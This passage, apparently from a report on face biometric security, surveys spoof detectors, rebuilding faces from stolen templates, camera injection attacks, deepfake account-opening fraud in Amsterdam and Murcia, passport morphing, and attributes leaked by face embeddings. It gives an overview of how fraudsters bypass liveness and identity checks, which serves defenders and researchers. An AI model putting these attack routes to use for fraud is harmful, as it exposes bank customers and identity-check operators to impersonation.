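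The column for the best detector overstates how well any one product performs, because a different product may lead in each row. A bank normally buys one detector, and an attacker can choose the attack that it handles worst. The ID R&D detector caught every ordinary print and screen attack but missed 42% of attacks of two undisclosed types. When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate detectors, the total worked better than the best single detector for every kind of impersonation attack.

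A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more customers. The best detector had to reject 20% of genuine images to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks. The perfect score on silicone masks is uncertain because it comes from only 207 images. A detector that misses 1% of such masks would still have about a one in eight chance of catching all 207.

Of the ten detectors that did best on video, seven missed fewer attacks on video than on still pictures from the same sessions, two did equally well on both, and one did worse on video. However, there were only 79 attack videos, so a difference of one percentage point is less than one attack. False alarm rates varied by race and sex, but no group had higher rates across all the detectors.

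### Unfamiliar cameras and attacks

A detector can do very well on pictures like those it was trained on and badly on others. In August 2026, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues measured this in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* by training each detector on one of four public collections of genuine faces, prints and screens, then testing it on all four. They scored each detector by the average of its APCER and BPCER, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

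One study started from 30 general-purpose image networks. A simple classifier using fixed features from one large network, InternViT-6B, had an average error of 1.6% on the training collection and 32.0% on the other three. Adjusting the networks themselves worked better. One of the two best adjusted networks had an error of 0.4% on the training collection and 19.8% on the others.

An error rate of nearly one in five is far too high for a bank. The collections differ in cameras, lighting and how the attacks were made, so the test does not show which of these differences caused the errors. Training on varied cameras was evidently not enough to prevent them. The OULU-NPU collection was recorded with six phone models, the most varied set of cameras in the study. Yet the same adjusted network had an average error of 21.4% across all four collections after training on OULU-NPU, and only 3.5% after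 training on the Replay-Attack collection.

These error rates are not comparable with NIST's because the thresholds were set differently. NIST fixed the false alarm rate on its own genuine images and then counted missed attacks, whereas the 2026 study set each threshold on one collection and usually applied it to another. A bank that installs a detector without adjusting it to its customers' cameras faces conditions more like those in the 2026 study.

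### Language models as detectors

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, could in principle recognise a tablet or a sheet of paper without special training. In 2024, Shi and colleagues showed GPT-4V and Gemini colour, infrared and depth images that included prints, screens, paper masks and rigid masks, and asked whether the faces were real. They saw considerable potential in the models, but found that the answers depended on how they worded the question.

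The 2026 study's results for smaller models are less encouraging. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues had 16 openly available models rate each picture from 0 for an attack to 1 for a genuine face. The best had an average error of 31.1%, and several did no better than guessing. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B had an error of exactly 50% on all four collections, as a detector would if it gave every picture the same verdict. InternVL3-8B had an error of 9.2% on one collection and 47.3% on another, so testing it only on the first would have greatly understated its error on the second.

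InternVL3-8B did much better after further training on OULU-NPU, with an error of 3.2% on that collection and an average of 17% on the other three. These results are similar to those of the best of the adjusted image networks, but the language model can also explain its decision in words.

All 16 models were small (2 to 13 billion parameters), so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Cost and speed may also matter more than accuracy for a service that checks millions of faces.

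### Can a stolen embedding become a physical attack?

Mai and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a thief could print a face rebuilt from a template or turn it into a mask, but they tested only digital images. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested prints and on-screen images in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems to Template Inversion Attacks* (2023).

The two Idiap researchers started with ArcFace embeddings of people in MOBIO, a set of recordings made with mobile devices. They rebuilt each face in three dimensions and turned it to the angle that brought its embedding closest to the stolen one. They showed the faces on a tablet and printed them on ordinary paper with an office laser printer, then photographed the tablet and the prints with three phones. *On the Information in Deep Biometric Templates* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2024) gives the full results. The table shows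 how often recognisers accepted the faces at a false match rate of one in 1,000, with no attack detector in place. The ranges cover the three phones.

| Attacked recogniser | Attacker has ArcFace's parameters | Fed in directly | Shown on a tablet | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | Yes | 86.7% | 81.0–86.2% | 82.9–85.2% |
| ArcFace | No | 62.9% | 51.0–58.6% | 51.9–54.3% |
| ElasticFace | Yes | 78.1% | 73.8–79.0% | 70.5–73.3% |
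| ElasticFace | No | 55.2% | 46.7–52.9% | 46.2–49.0% |
| RepVGG | Yes | 49.0% | 42.4–51.0% | 46.7–48.1% |
| RepVGG | No | 32.9% | 27.1–32.9% | 32.4–34.3% |

Showing rebuilt faces to a camera, rather than feeding them straight into the software, reduced the success rate by at most 12 percentage points, and often by much less. Earlier studies that skipped the camera therefore did not exaggerate the danger much, at least for systems without a detector. The percentages are all multiples of 1/210, which suggests 210 attempts per figure, so small differences between phones, or between paper and screen, could easily be due to chance.

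Turning the face to a better angle helped prints the most. When the attacker knew ArcFace's parameters and the camera was an iPhone, it raised their success rate from 65% to 83%. The inverter also affected how much the success rate fell when faces were shown to a camera instead of fed in directly. Against ArcFace, faces from NbNet succeeded 15% of the time when fed in directly and 9% when shown on a tablet, while the rate for faces from a later inverter fell only from 26% to 25%.

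Neurotechnology's VeriLook, a commercial detector, stopped many of these attacks. When Otroshi Shahreza tested it on the iPhone pictures, it caught every print but missed 31% of the tablet images, and it rejected 15.7% of the genuine pictures. An operator would hardly tolerate so many false alarms, and a looser threshold would let more attacks through. However, the genuine pictures came from the older MOBIO recordings, so their quality may have raised the false alarm rate. Other products might also do better, since none of Neurotechnology's detectors had ranked among NIST's ten best for impersonation with prints or screens.

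The study does not report the IAPMR, the share of attacks that both pass the detector and match the victim. If the recogniser matches about 84% of the tablet images and the detector misses 31% of them, the IAPMR for tablet images is between 15% and 31%, or about 26% if the two outcomes are independent. For prints it would be zero, because the detector caught all of them.

A thief can turn a stolen embedding into a physical attack that works against an undefended camera at a lenient threshold. The success rates would be lower at a false match rate of one in a million, but the study did not test this. A stolen photograph would be a better starting point, since ArcFace accepted 99.98% of genuine pairs in MOBIO at the same lenient threshold.

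Depth sensors would stop these prints and screens, but possibly not a mask. In *Template Inversion Attack against Face Recognition Systems using 3D Face Reconstruction*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2023) mention a mask as a possible use of their rebuilt faces, but they did not make one. The generator has to guess much of the face's shape because the embedding came from a flat picture. Idiap's *GaFaR* project page provides the captured images of the prints and screens publicly, so developers can test their own detectors on them.

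### Phones, webcams and border gates

How useful a stolen face is depends largely on the camera. A phone that unlocks with a depth sensor can reject any flat picture, so a thief with a leaked portrait would also need a convincing mask and the phone itself. Some apps on the phone may lack this protection. A bank's selfie check, for example, may use only the ordinary front camera.

An ordinary webcam gives the bank only a colour picture or video. The NIST results apply most directly to this case, and those for the hardest attack types show how much can still get through. The attacker is also alone and has time to prepare. The bank can ask the person to move and limit the number of attempts, but it must also work out whether the picture came from a camera at all.

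An officer at a staffed border gate can see someone holding up a tablet or wearing a paper mask, so silicone masks and make-up are more plausible attacks there. An impostor also risks arrest on the spot. However, the gates may have weaker technical protection than a phone. Ngan and colleagues note that border control cameras in some countries have no detection hardware, so a remote server has to detect attacks from the image alone.

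Gates also need low false alarm rates. If one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor and the detector rejects 1% of genuine travellers, officers handle about 1,000 false alarms for every impostor. Operators of busy gates therefore tend to choose lenient thresholds and accept more missed attacks. A bank can be stricter, because fraud is expensive and a rejected customer can try again or visit a branch.

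## How do attackers feed false images past the camera?

A print or a tablet held up to a phone's camera leaves traces in the picture, such as glare or paper texture. An injection attack avoids these traces because it replaces the camera's signal with other images. Remote identity checks are the natural target because customers take the selfie on their own phone or computer, so a bank may be relying on pictures from a criminal's equipment.

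### Where false images can enter

Each frame goes from the camera to the operating system, then to the bank's app or web page, and then over the internet to the bank's server. An attacker can substitute another picture at any of these stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Why the bank may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Installs a virtual camera, a program that the computer lists alongside real cameras | A web page receives little more than a camera's name and its pictures |
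| Device | Runs the app in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone | The emulator reports a plausible phone model |
| App | Intercepts the app's requests for new frames and returns other pictures, known as hooking | The rest of the app works normally |
| Network | Sends the server false images in the format that the app uses | The message looks like any other from the app |
| Server | Swaps pictures after they arrive | The attacker has already broken into the bank's systems |

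An encrypted connection does not prevent the first four attacks, because it only protects data travelling between the phone and the server, and the attacker operates the phone.

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an injection attack as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts features from it. In face recognition, the attacker replaces the face image before the recogniser computes the embedding.

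A presentation attack detector that looks for paper or screen pixels may find nothing, because an injection attack uses neither. If the attacker injects a genuine recording of the victim, the skin, the depth and perhaps the pulse are real. Persona (2026), an identity verification vendor, acknowledges that such footage can pass image analysis. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, one expert argued that good detectors recognise screens so easily that attackers have a reason to bypass the camera. The NIST results suggest that only some detectors recognise screens that easily.

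Injection is also easier to repeat. An attacker who finds a way into one bank's app can reuse it for hundreds of applications without printing anything. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts from the European Association for Biometrics consider this the main difference in scale between the two kinds of attack. They also warn that border gates increasingly rely on digital connections that an attacker could tamper with. This is probably a smaller risk than the one to banks, because travellers don't control the gate's camera or cables.

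### From one portrait to a moving face

Many checks ask for a video, but an attacker with a single stolen portrait can make one. Animation software warps the portrait, frame by frame, to follow movements recorded from someone else. Face-swapping software starts with a video of the attacker and redraws the face in each frame with the victim's features, keeping the attacker's expression and head position. If the software is fast enough to work live, the attacker can turn left when asked, and the forged face will turn too.

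A frontal portrait doesn't show the side of the nose, the teeth or how the cheeks fold in a smile, so the software has to estimate them. The bank usually has no side view of the customer either, so the estimate only has to look plausible. Large head turns and a hand passing in front of the face are harder to render. A stolen video of the victim moving would leave less to estimate.

When someone opens an account remotely, the bank usually compares a selfie with the portrait on an identity document. A thief with a leaked document scan has both the document and a picture from which to forge the selfie. The forgery is also more likely to match because the bank compares it with the portrait it was made from. In the template inversion studies, rebuilt faces matched the original photograph much more often than they matched other photographs of the same person.

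The scans in the IDScan leak contain both a portrait and a document. A leak that also includes the victim's selfie, as in the Discord case, gives the thief a second picture, one without the security pattern that covers many licence portraits. The check can establish that the selfie and the document show the same person, but not that this person is the one applying.

### Malware that asked victims to film themselves

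Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* describes GoldPickaxe, iPhone and Android malware that the Singapore security company disclosed in 2024. It was disguised as Thai government apps, such as one for pensions, and prompted users to scan their face and photograph their identity card. It also intercepted text messages. On iPhones, the criminals persuaded victims to grant the permissions the malware needed rather than exploiting a software flaw. They didn't need the phone's own face template because they could make a new recording of the victim's face with the ordinary camera.

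Thailand announced a policy on face checks for banking in March 2023 and began enforcing it in July. Group-IB found the first traces of GoldPickaxe in early October.

The evidence that criminals used the recordings is less direct. Group-IB had no documented case of anyone using them to enter an account. However, the Thai police said that criminals were installing banking apps on their own Android phones and using captured face scans to pass the checks. A Vietnamese victim lost more than 40,000 US dollars after completing a face scan in a malicious app. Group-IB thought the app was probably GoldPickaxe but could not confirm it.

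*GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe*, a later warning from the Bangladeshi government's incident response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, reports that the malware has returned. It mentions 19 samples, one of them configured to target 118 banking apps. That figure reflects what the criminals intended to attack, not how many accounts they entered.

### A conviction in Amsterdam and an arrest in Murcia

In 2025 a Dutch man opened dozens of accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports from the trial that he paired victims' identity documents with doctored selfies based on his own face. Some documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their papers when asked. The bank discovered the fraud because one application combined a woman's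 document with a selfie of a man.

The man said someone else had made the images by controlling his computer remotely. iProov (2026), which sells checks for live faces, writes that police found fake documents and debit cards in his car, along with chat logs in which he asked ChatGPT how to get around the bank's security.

A man used deepfake photos of victims to open 47 accounts at ABN Amro, and criminals used the accounts for, among other things, fraud in which callers pretend to be from a bank's helpdesk, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). On 17 June 2026 the Amsterdam court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Six months of the sentence are suspended, and he must pay the bank just over 13,000 euros, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

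The case may have continued in the autumn. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that a second suspect was arrested on 28 October in a bank fraud that used false documents and digital techniques. The broadcaster doesn't name the bank, but a co-suspect's sentence of two and a half years in June is consistent with this case.

iProov notes that it is unclear from public reports whether the man injected the selfies or uploaded them as files. If the bank accepted uploads, he didn't need to bypass a camera.

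The second case fits the definition better. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) reported that Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia in August 2026. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), police allege that he made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks. He was allegedly trying to obtain digital certificates, which in Spain can produce legally recognised signatures. He allegedly changed his face with software during the calls and used a custom lighting rig to imitate the security features of genuine documents. Police say the software failed briefly and showed his real face.

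Both men were caught through a visible mistake, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy forgeries. Neither case has a known connection to a leaked face database. The Amsterdam documents show that a thief may not need one, because people will send a copy of their passport to a stranger who offers a flat.

Figures for the overall growth of injection attacks come from companies that sell the defences. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* says many identity verification vendors have reported a rise. In a market report and buyer's guide, Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence forecast more than four billion attacks by 2028. Vendors can count only the attacks their products detect, so better detection raises the count even if the number of attacks stays the same.

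### Checking the camera, the response and the video

The most direct defence is proof that the pictures came from a genuine camera. Many phones contain a secure chip with a secret key. The bank sends a random number, and the chip signs it along with a statement that the phone and the app are unmodified. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. But the signed statement only covers the software at that moment. Protection is stronger if the camera signs every frame, because a substituted frame would lack a valid signature.

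Biometric experts quoted by Biometric Update say a camera's own software could digitally sign its images, but they think this is unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras have no such protection. A bank can require customers to use a phone app instead of a web page, though it would lose customers whose phones are old or unusual.

Even a perfect signature proves only that a real camera took the picture. An attacker can still point that camera at a screen, but the picture will then contain the glare and pixel patterns that a presentation attack detector looks for. The bank therefore needs both signatures and a detector.

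Random challenges work well against prerecorded videos. If a phone flashes six colours, each chosen from four, a recording has a 1 in 4,096 chance of showing the right sequence. A live face swap is much harder to stop this way, because the attacker's real skin reflects the colours and the software may carry the light over to the forged face. A strict time limit could catch the delay from computing the swap, but it would also reject honest customers, because ordinary phones and connections cause delays too.

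Detectors of synthetic video look for repetitive patterns left by image generators, edges where the forged face meets real hair or skin, and flicker between frames. A genuine recording of the victim, like those GoldPickaxe collected, contains no forgery to detect. A random challenge would expose such a recording, so each method catches some attacks that the other misses.

### What the standards require

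CEN's specification, CEN/TS 18099, separates the method of an injection attack (such as a virtual camera) from the images it delivers (such as a face swap). A system can defend against either, but a tester has to consider the combinations, because a system that blocks face swaps from a virtual camera might still accept a genuine recording from an emulator. The tester also checks how often the system rejects honest users, and rates each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge it requires.

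The specification does not cover how to evaluate cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, so a system that relies on signed pictures needs a separate test of the signatures. CEN approved the specification in October 2024 for an initial three years, with a consultation after two years on whether to make it a full European standard.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European text. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO took up the project after a vote that closed on 25 December 2024. A first draft followed in April 2025, and ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* still listed the standard as a working draft in mid-2026. According to Biometric Update, another European specification, ETSI TS 119 461 on remote identity checks, already requires testing for injection attacks.

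Few independent tests of injection attack detection have public results. The NIST test of 82 detectors covered only presentation attacks, and a laboratory's pass under CEN/TS 18099 does not give banks an error rate for comparing products.

### One photograph that matches two people

According to iProov, software had blended the woman's eyes and mouth into the man's face in the ABN AMRO application that exposed the fraud. A morphing attack uses such a blend to make one enrolment photograph match two people. In the usual scenario, someone with a clean record applies for a passport using a photograph that blends their face with a wanted person's. The passport is genuine, and both people can travel on it.

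The blend works because a template can lie between two people's embeddings. In the earlier three-number example, the customer had the embedding (2, 1, 2) and a stranger had (1, 2, −2), with a similarity of 0. Their sum is (3, 3, 0), which has a similarity of 0.71 to each of them. A threshold of 0.6 would accept both. In general, if two people's embeddings have a similarity c, the ideal morph has a similarity to each of

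√((1 + c) / 2)

Accomplices who look alike therefore get a better morph. With c = 0.3, the similarity rises to 0.81.

At the gate, the camera takes a new picture, which is less similar to the morph than the original photograph was. If the new picture has a similarity of 0.60 to the original, the multiplication rule used for rebuilt faces would put its similarity to the ideal morph of two strangers at about 0.42. That easily passes a threshold of 0.20, which gave one recogniser a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000, but fails the same recogniser's threshold of 0.53 for one in a million. Strict thresholds therefore help against morphs, but as usual they also turn away more honest travellers.

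In *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion*, Colbois, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) averaged two people's embeddings and used template inversion to turn the average into a picture, called a morph. The table shows how often the morphs matched both people when compared using ArcFace at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The photographs came from FRGC, a standard test collection. The middle column counts a morph as successful if it matched at least one photograph of each person, and the last column gives the chance that it matched a single photograph of each.

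| How the researchers made the morph | Several pictures each | One picture each |
|---|---|---|
| Simple inverter built for ArcFace | 89.9% | 74.8% |
| Simple inverter built for ElasticFace | 79.7% | 61.5% |
| MIPGAN, an older method that uses StyleGAN and ArcFace | 73.2% | 54.8% |
| StyleGAN inverter built for ArcFace | 42.8% | 22.8% |
| StyleGAN inverter built for ElasticFace | 16.5% | 5.9% |

The second row shows a more realistic attack than the first, because an attacker rarely knows which recogniser a border agency uses. The most successful morphs also looked the least convincing, with strong blurring outside the face, so a clerk might reject them. The StyleGAN morphs looked realistic but matched both people much less often.

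Colbois and colleagues also ran the morphs through an existing detector of generated images. Its equal error rate was 0.18% for MIPGAN morphs but between 5.6% and 11.6% for the new morphs. The genuine pictures came from a different collection than the morphs, which may have affected these figures. At an equal error rate of 7%, a passport office with a million honest applicants would have to examine 70,000 false alarms.

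A morph corrupts the database from the start. Even though every later comparison works as designed, the record still matches the wrong person. Switching to a better recogniser may not help, because the operator computes the new template from the same blended photograph.

Comparing a morph with a trusted live picture can sometimes reveal the blend. In the example, subtracting the customer's embedding, (2, 1, 2), from the morph's, (3, 3, 0), leaves the accomplice's, (1, 2, −2). Real pictures vary too much to give such an exact result, but a large remainder that resembles another face would be a reason to investigate.

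Live capture at enrolment prevents morphing attacks when an official takes the photograph at the counter, because the applicant can't submit an edited file. This requires an honest official and a camera that nobody has tampered with. Applicants who take the live picture on their own phones could inject a morph instead. Live capture also can't stop someone with forged papers from enrolling their own face under another name, and morphs in existing passports remain usable until those passports expire.

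## What do face embeddings reveal besides identity?

A thief can use a face embedding to estimate the person's sex, age and ethnicity, and often to tell whether they wore glasses or a hat in the picture. Researchers call this attribute leakage and measure it with a fairly simple test.

### The classifier test

To test whether face embeddings contain information about sex, a tester runs photographs of people whose sex is known through a trained recogniser, without changing the recogniser. The tester then trains a much smaller network, the classifier, to predict sex from the embeddings alone, and tries it on embeddings of other people. If the classifier does better than guessing, the embeddings contain information about sex.

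A classifier that predicts sex or ethnicity from face embeddings must be tested on people who were not in its training data. These attributes rarely differ between two pictures of the same person, so the classifier could recognise someone from its training data and repeat the label it learned. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) excluded 552 people from one of its test collections because the same names appeared in the training data.

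A failed attempt to predict an attribute from embeddings is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the classifier may have been too simple or trained on too few examples. When Öztürk and colleagues predicted sex from ArcFace embeddings with a linear classifier, which only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, it scored 65.1%. A network with four hidden layers scored 95.8% on the same embeddings. They therefore try four kinds of classifier and report the best score. This precaution matters even more when someone claims to have removed an attribute from embeddings.

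### Balanced accuracy

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading for rare attributes. One test set used in *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) contained 50 pictures of people in sunglasses and 3,631 of people without them. A program that ignored the embedding and always answered "no sunglasses" would be right 98.6% of the time.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by scoring each group separately and averaging the results:

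balanced accuracy = ½ × (share correct among people with the attribute + share correct among people without it)

A program that always answers "no sunglasses" gets 0% in the first group and 100% in the second, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50%, the same as a coin toss. With four groups, the average covers all four, and guessing gives 25%.

Terhörst and colleagues predicted whether celebrities were wearing hats from ArcFace embeddings of their photos, with a balanced accuracy of 92.8%. *ID2image* (Li, Smith and Huber, 2023) made the same prediction using ArcFace embeddings from the same photo collection, but reported plain accuracy. Its classifier scored 96.7%, the same as always answering "no hat", so the score doesn't show whether the classifier learned anything. About 495 of the 15,000 test pictures would include hats, and a classifier that found 300 of them and raised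 300 false alarms would also score 96.7%, with a balanced accuracy of 79%.

### A survey of 113 attributes

Terhörst and colleagues carried out the first broad survey of what face embeddings reveal. They used two photo collections: CelebA, with over 200,000 pictures of more than 10,000 celebrities and 40 labels per picture, and LFW, a set of news photographs with up to 73 labels each. Both collections label some of the same attributes, such as sex, so the total of 113 counts these twice. The researchers computed FaceNet embeddings of 128 numbers and ArcFace embeddings of 512. For each pairing of collection and recogniser, they trained one classifier on 70% of the people to predict all of the collection's attributes together, and tested it on the other 30%.

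The classifier also estimated how sure it was of each answer. It processed each embedding 100 times with random parts of itself switched off, and counted an answer as reliable if the results were high and agreed with one another. The researchers then sorted the attributes into three classes:

- **Easily predictable:** balanced accuracy above 90% on all test pictures.
- **Predictable:** above 90% only on the half of the pictures where the classifier was most confident.
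- **Hardly predictable:** below 90% on both.

Of the 113 attributes, 39 were easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable. The table shows the balanced accuracy for some of the CelebA attributes.

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace | ArcFace, most confident half | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% | Easily |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% | 100% | Easily |
| Wearing a hat | 95.4% | 92.8% | 99.0% | Easily |
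| Grey hair | 93.0% | 91.1% | 98.8% | Easily |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% | 98.7% | Easily |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% | 94.5% | Predictable |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% | Predictable |
| Big nose | 77.4% | 75.8% | 87.1% | Hardly |
| Blurry picture | 74.3% | 68.2% | 78.4% | Hardly |
| Oval face | 63.4% | 61.9% | 68.1% | Hardly |

The label "hardly predictable" understates a balanced accuracy of 77%, which is far better than guessing. Each attribute is classed by its result on whichever recogniser leaked more, usually FaceNet. Smiling, for example, counts as predictable only because of FaceNet. Across all CelebA pictures, 13 of the 40 attributes exceeded 90% with FaceNet and 10 with ArcFace.

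The gap was much wider on LFW, where balanced accuracy for predicting sex was 98.3% with FaceNet and 83.9% with ArcFace. Terhörst and colleagues suspected that ArcFace embeddings hold the same information in a more complicated form, which takes more training pictures to learn than LFW provides.

The LFW results are generally less reliable. The labels are scores from an older classifier, and the researchers kept only those that looked clearly right and discarded about half. This probably made the test easier by removing borderline cases. Fifteen attributes had very few examples left. The paper classifies one of them, the goatee, as easily predictable based on ten test pictures with goatees, although it marks such results as weak.

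### Why did hats do better than noses?

Terhörst and colleagues found that hairstyle, hair colour, beards and accessories were the easiest attributes to predict from face embeddings, although a good recogniser should ignore them. They had expected the shape of the face, eyes, nose and mouth to be the easiest, because a recogniser needs stable features.

The labels may be part of the explanation. People agree on whether someone is wearing a hat, but "big nose" and "oval face" are matters of opinion, and a classifier can't predict inconsistent labels well.

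Some of the high scores may also reflect sex. In CelebA and another large collection, about 65–72% of women but fewer than 0.3% of men wear make-up, according to *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026). Suppose a test set has 100 women, 70 of them with make-up, and 100 men without. A program that is given only each person's sex, and answers "make-up" for every woman and "no make-up" for every man, would get all 70 faces with make-up right and 100 of the 130 without, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. The ArcFace result for heavy make-up was 88.7%, so the embeddings may reveal little about make-up beyond the wearer's sex. The evidence is stronger for beards. About 40% of men in these collections have facial hair, so guessing from sex alone would score about 81%, while the ArcFace result for "no beard" was 90.8%. Hats and glasses are stronger evidence still, since both sexes wear them.

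Many of the well-predicted features, such as baldness and grey hair, usually stay the same from one picture of a person to the next. Smiling, which can change within a second, was predicted much less accurately.

### Sex, ethnicity and age in current recognisers

In a stricter test in 2026, Öztürk and colleagues trained classifiers on ArcFace embeddings of 3.1 million pictures from one collection and tested them on different people from other collections. The best classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 96.0% for sex and 90.0% for ethnicity (African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian). The result for sex supports the suspicion that ArcFace did poorly on LFW because of too little training data.

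A classifier with a balanced accuracy of 90% can still be wrong about most of the people it assigns to a small minority. Suppose a leak covers a million people in four groups, with 20,000 in one of them, and the classifier is right about 90% of each group and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. It would find 18,000 of the 20,000 but also wrongly assign about 33,000 others to the group, so only 36% of the people on a thief's list would belong there. Members of the group would still be about 18 times as common on the list as in a random sample of the leak.

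In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) used an ArcFace network with a small classifier attached to predict age, sex and ethnicity. Its plain accuracy was 60.3% for age group, 94.3% for sex and 71.3% across seven ethnic groups. Its average error for age was 4.4 years, measured from the middle of each age group. The researchers appear to have trained the ArcFace network further on this task instead of freezing it, so a thief with only stored embeddings would probably do somewhat worse.

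### Body mass, pose and image quality

The evidence on body mass is weaker. *An Examination of Bias of Facial Analysis based BMI Prediction Models* (2022) summarises a comparison of seven ways to describe a face, including ArcFace embeddings. The average error in body mass index (BMI) was between 2.3 and 3.8 points on one photo collection and between 3.2 and 4.3 on another, or 7 to 13 kilograms for someone 1.75 metres tall. If BMI in a population follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, always guessing the average gives an error of about four points, so the less accurate of these methods would be of little use in that population.

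*MeFEm* (Borets and Botman, 2026) reports that methods that do well on one image collection do much worse on another, and it combines 13,303 images from three sources for a fairer test. *AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that BMI was the most strongly encoded of four attributes, ahead of sex and viewing angle. However, it studied systems that recognise people by their whole body, so the result is only weak evidence about faces.

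Embeddings also contain information about the particular photograph. Li and colleagues used ArcFace embeddings to predict where 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, were in the picture. The average error was 7.3% of the distance between the eyes, compared with 11% for always guessing the average positions. The predicted points give a rough idea of which way the head was turned.

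*Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro et al., 2025) used over 120,000 generated pictures of artificial people, changing one feature at a time in small steps. It then checked whether the same change moved similar embeddings in the same direction, as it would if the recogniser had not learned to ignore that feature. FaceNet, ArcFace and the newer AdaFace were all most sensitive to head angle and age, and least sensitive to contrast and lighting.

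*Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) examined how widely one person's embeddings spread. Profile views and poor image quality increased the spread most, while age differences had a weak and inconsistent effect. This may be compatible with Leroy and colleagues' findings, because ageing could move embeddings in a consistent direction without moving them far, and software-generated ageing may differ from real ageing.

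### Why the information is there

Face embeddings can encode sex and ethnicity even though recognisers aren't trained to predict them, because both help to tell people apart. A recogniser that places men and women in different regions of the embedding space rules out about half of all possible confusions. This fits Grother's finding that false matches are more common between people of the same sex, age and region of origin.

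In principle, a recogniser could give everyone a random code, which would make it impossible to predict a new person's sex from their code, however well the system worked. But a recogniser can't look up a code for people who were not in its training data. It has to compute the embedding from the visible features of the face, and people who share many of these features tend to get similar embeddings.

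Leroy and colleagues found evidence for this in pictures of 1,965 celebrities. For each of CelebA's 40 attributes, they measured how much it varied between pictures of the same person and how strongly it affected the distances between different people's embeddings. Attributes that varied less between pictures of the same person tended to have a stronger effect, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66 for the five recognisers they tested.

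Changeable features such as pose, expression or a hat survive in embeddings because training only weakly pulls pictures of one person together once they are close enough. In ArcFace, an embedding lies on average 28 degrees from its own person's centre and 67 degrees from the nearest other centre. At those angles, the nearest other centre adds only about 0.00004 to the training loss, even with the margin. Removing the remaining 28 degrees would therefore barely reduce the loss, and part of that deviation depends on these changeable features.

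In the three-number example, the customer's template is (2, 1, 2) and the new selfie's embedding is (2, −1, 2), so they differ only in the sign of the second number. Suppose this number turns negative whenever someone wears glasses. The recogniser still accepts the selfie, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell that the customer wore glasses in it. In real embeddings, such a pattern is usually spread over many numbers, and the classifier has to learn it from examples.

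In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) estimated how much information about sex, age and yaw (how far the head is turned sideways) two face recognisers kept at different stages of training. Information about all three declined as training went on, fastest for yaw and slowest for age. At the end, the embeddings held the most information about age and the least about yaw. Training therefore removes some, but not all, of the information about changeable features.

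### Contested labels and familiar sources

If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect classifier will score about 90%. Labels generated by another network can instead inflate the score, because the classifier may learn to copy that network's mistakes, which are then scored as correct. Dhar and colleagues used such labels for sex, age and yaw.

The accuracy of automatic labels varies widely. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested three programs on 739 portraits of people whose sex was known. The programs identified it correctly 81%, 87% and 97% of the time. On 2,052 other portraits, the best program chose the correct age group out of five only 72% of the time.

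It is not clear what a correct ethnicity label would be. Sorting people into four groups leaves out many of them, including those with parents from two of the groups. At best, a high score means that the classifier agrees with whoever assigned the labels, and the person in the picture may have disagreed with that label. This limits what the studies can show about ancestry or identity, but the classifiers could still be misused, because someone who wants to discriminate can do so based on appearance. Unreliable labels are a more serious problem for sexual orientation, politics and illness, which are usually not visible.

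Results can look too good when the same people appear in the training and test data. *Face-to-BMI* (2017) describes a split in which everyone in the test set also appeared in the training set. A classifier could then do well by recognising people and returning roughly how heavy they were in the training data. Terhörst and colleagues avoided this by testing on people who were not in the training set, as did Öztürk and colleagues. A real thief might benefit from such an overlap, though, because a thief with labelled pictures of some of the victims could find their attributes with an ordinary face search.

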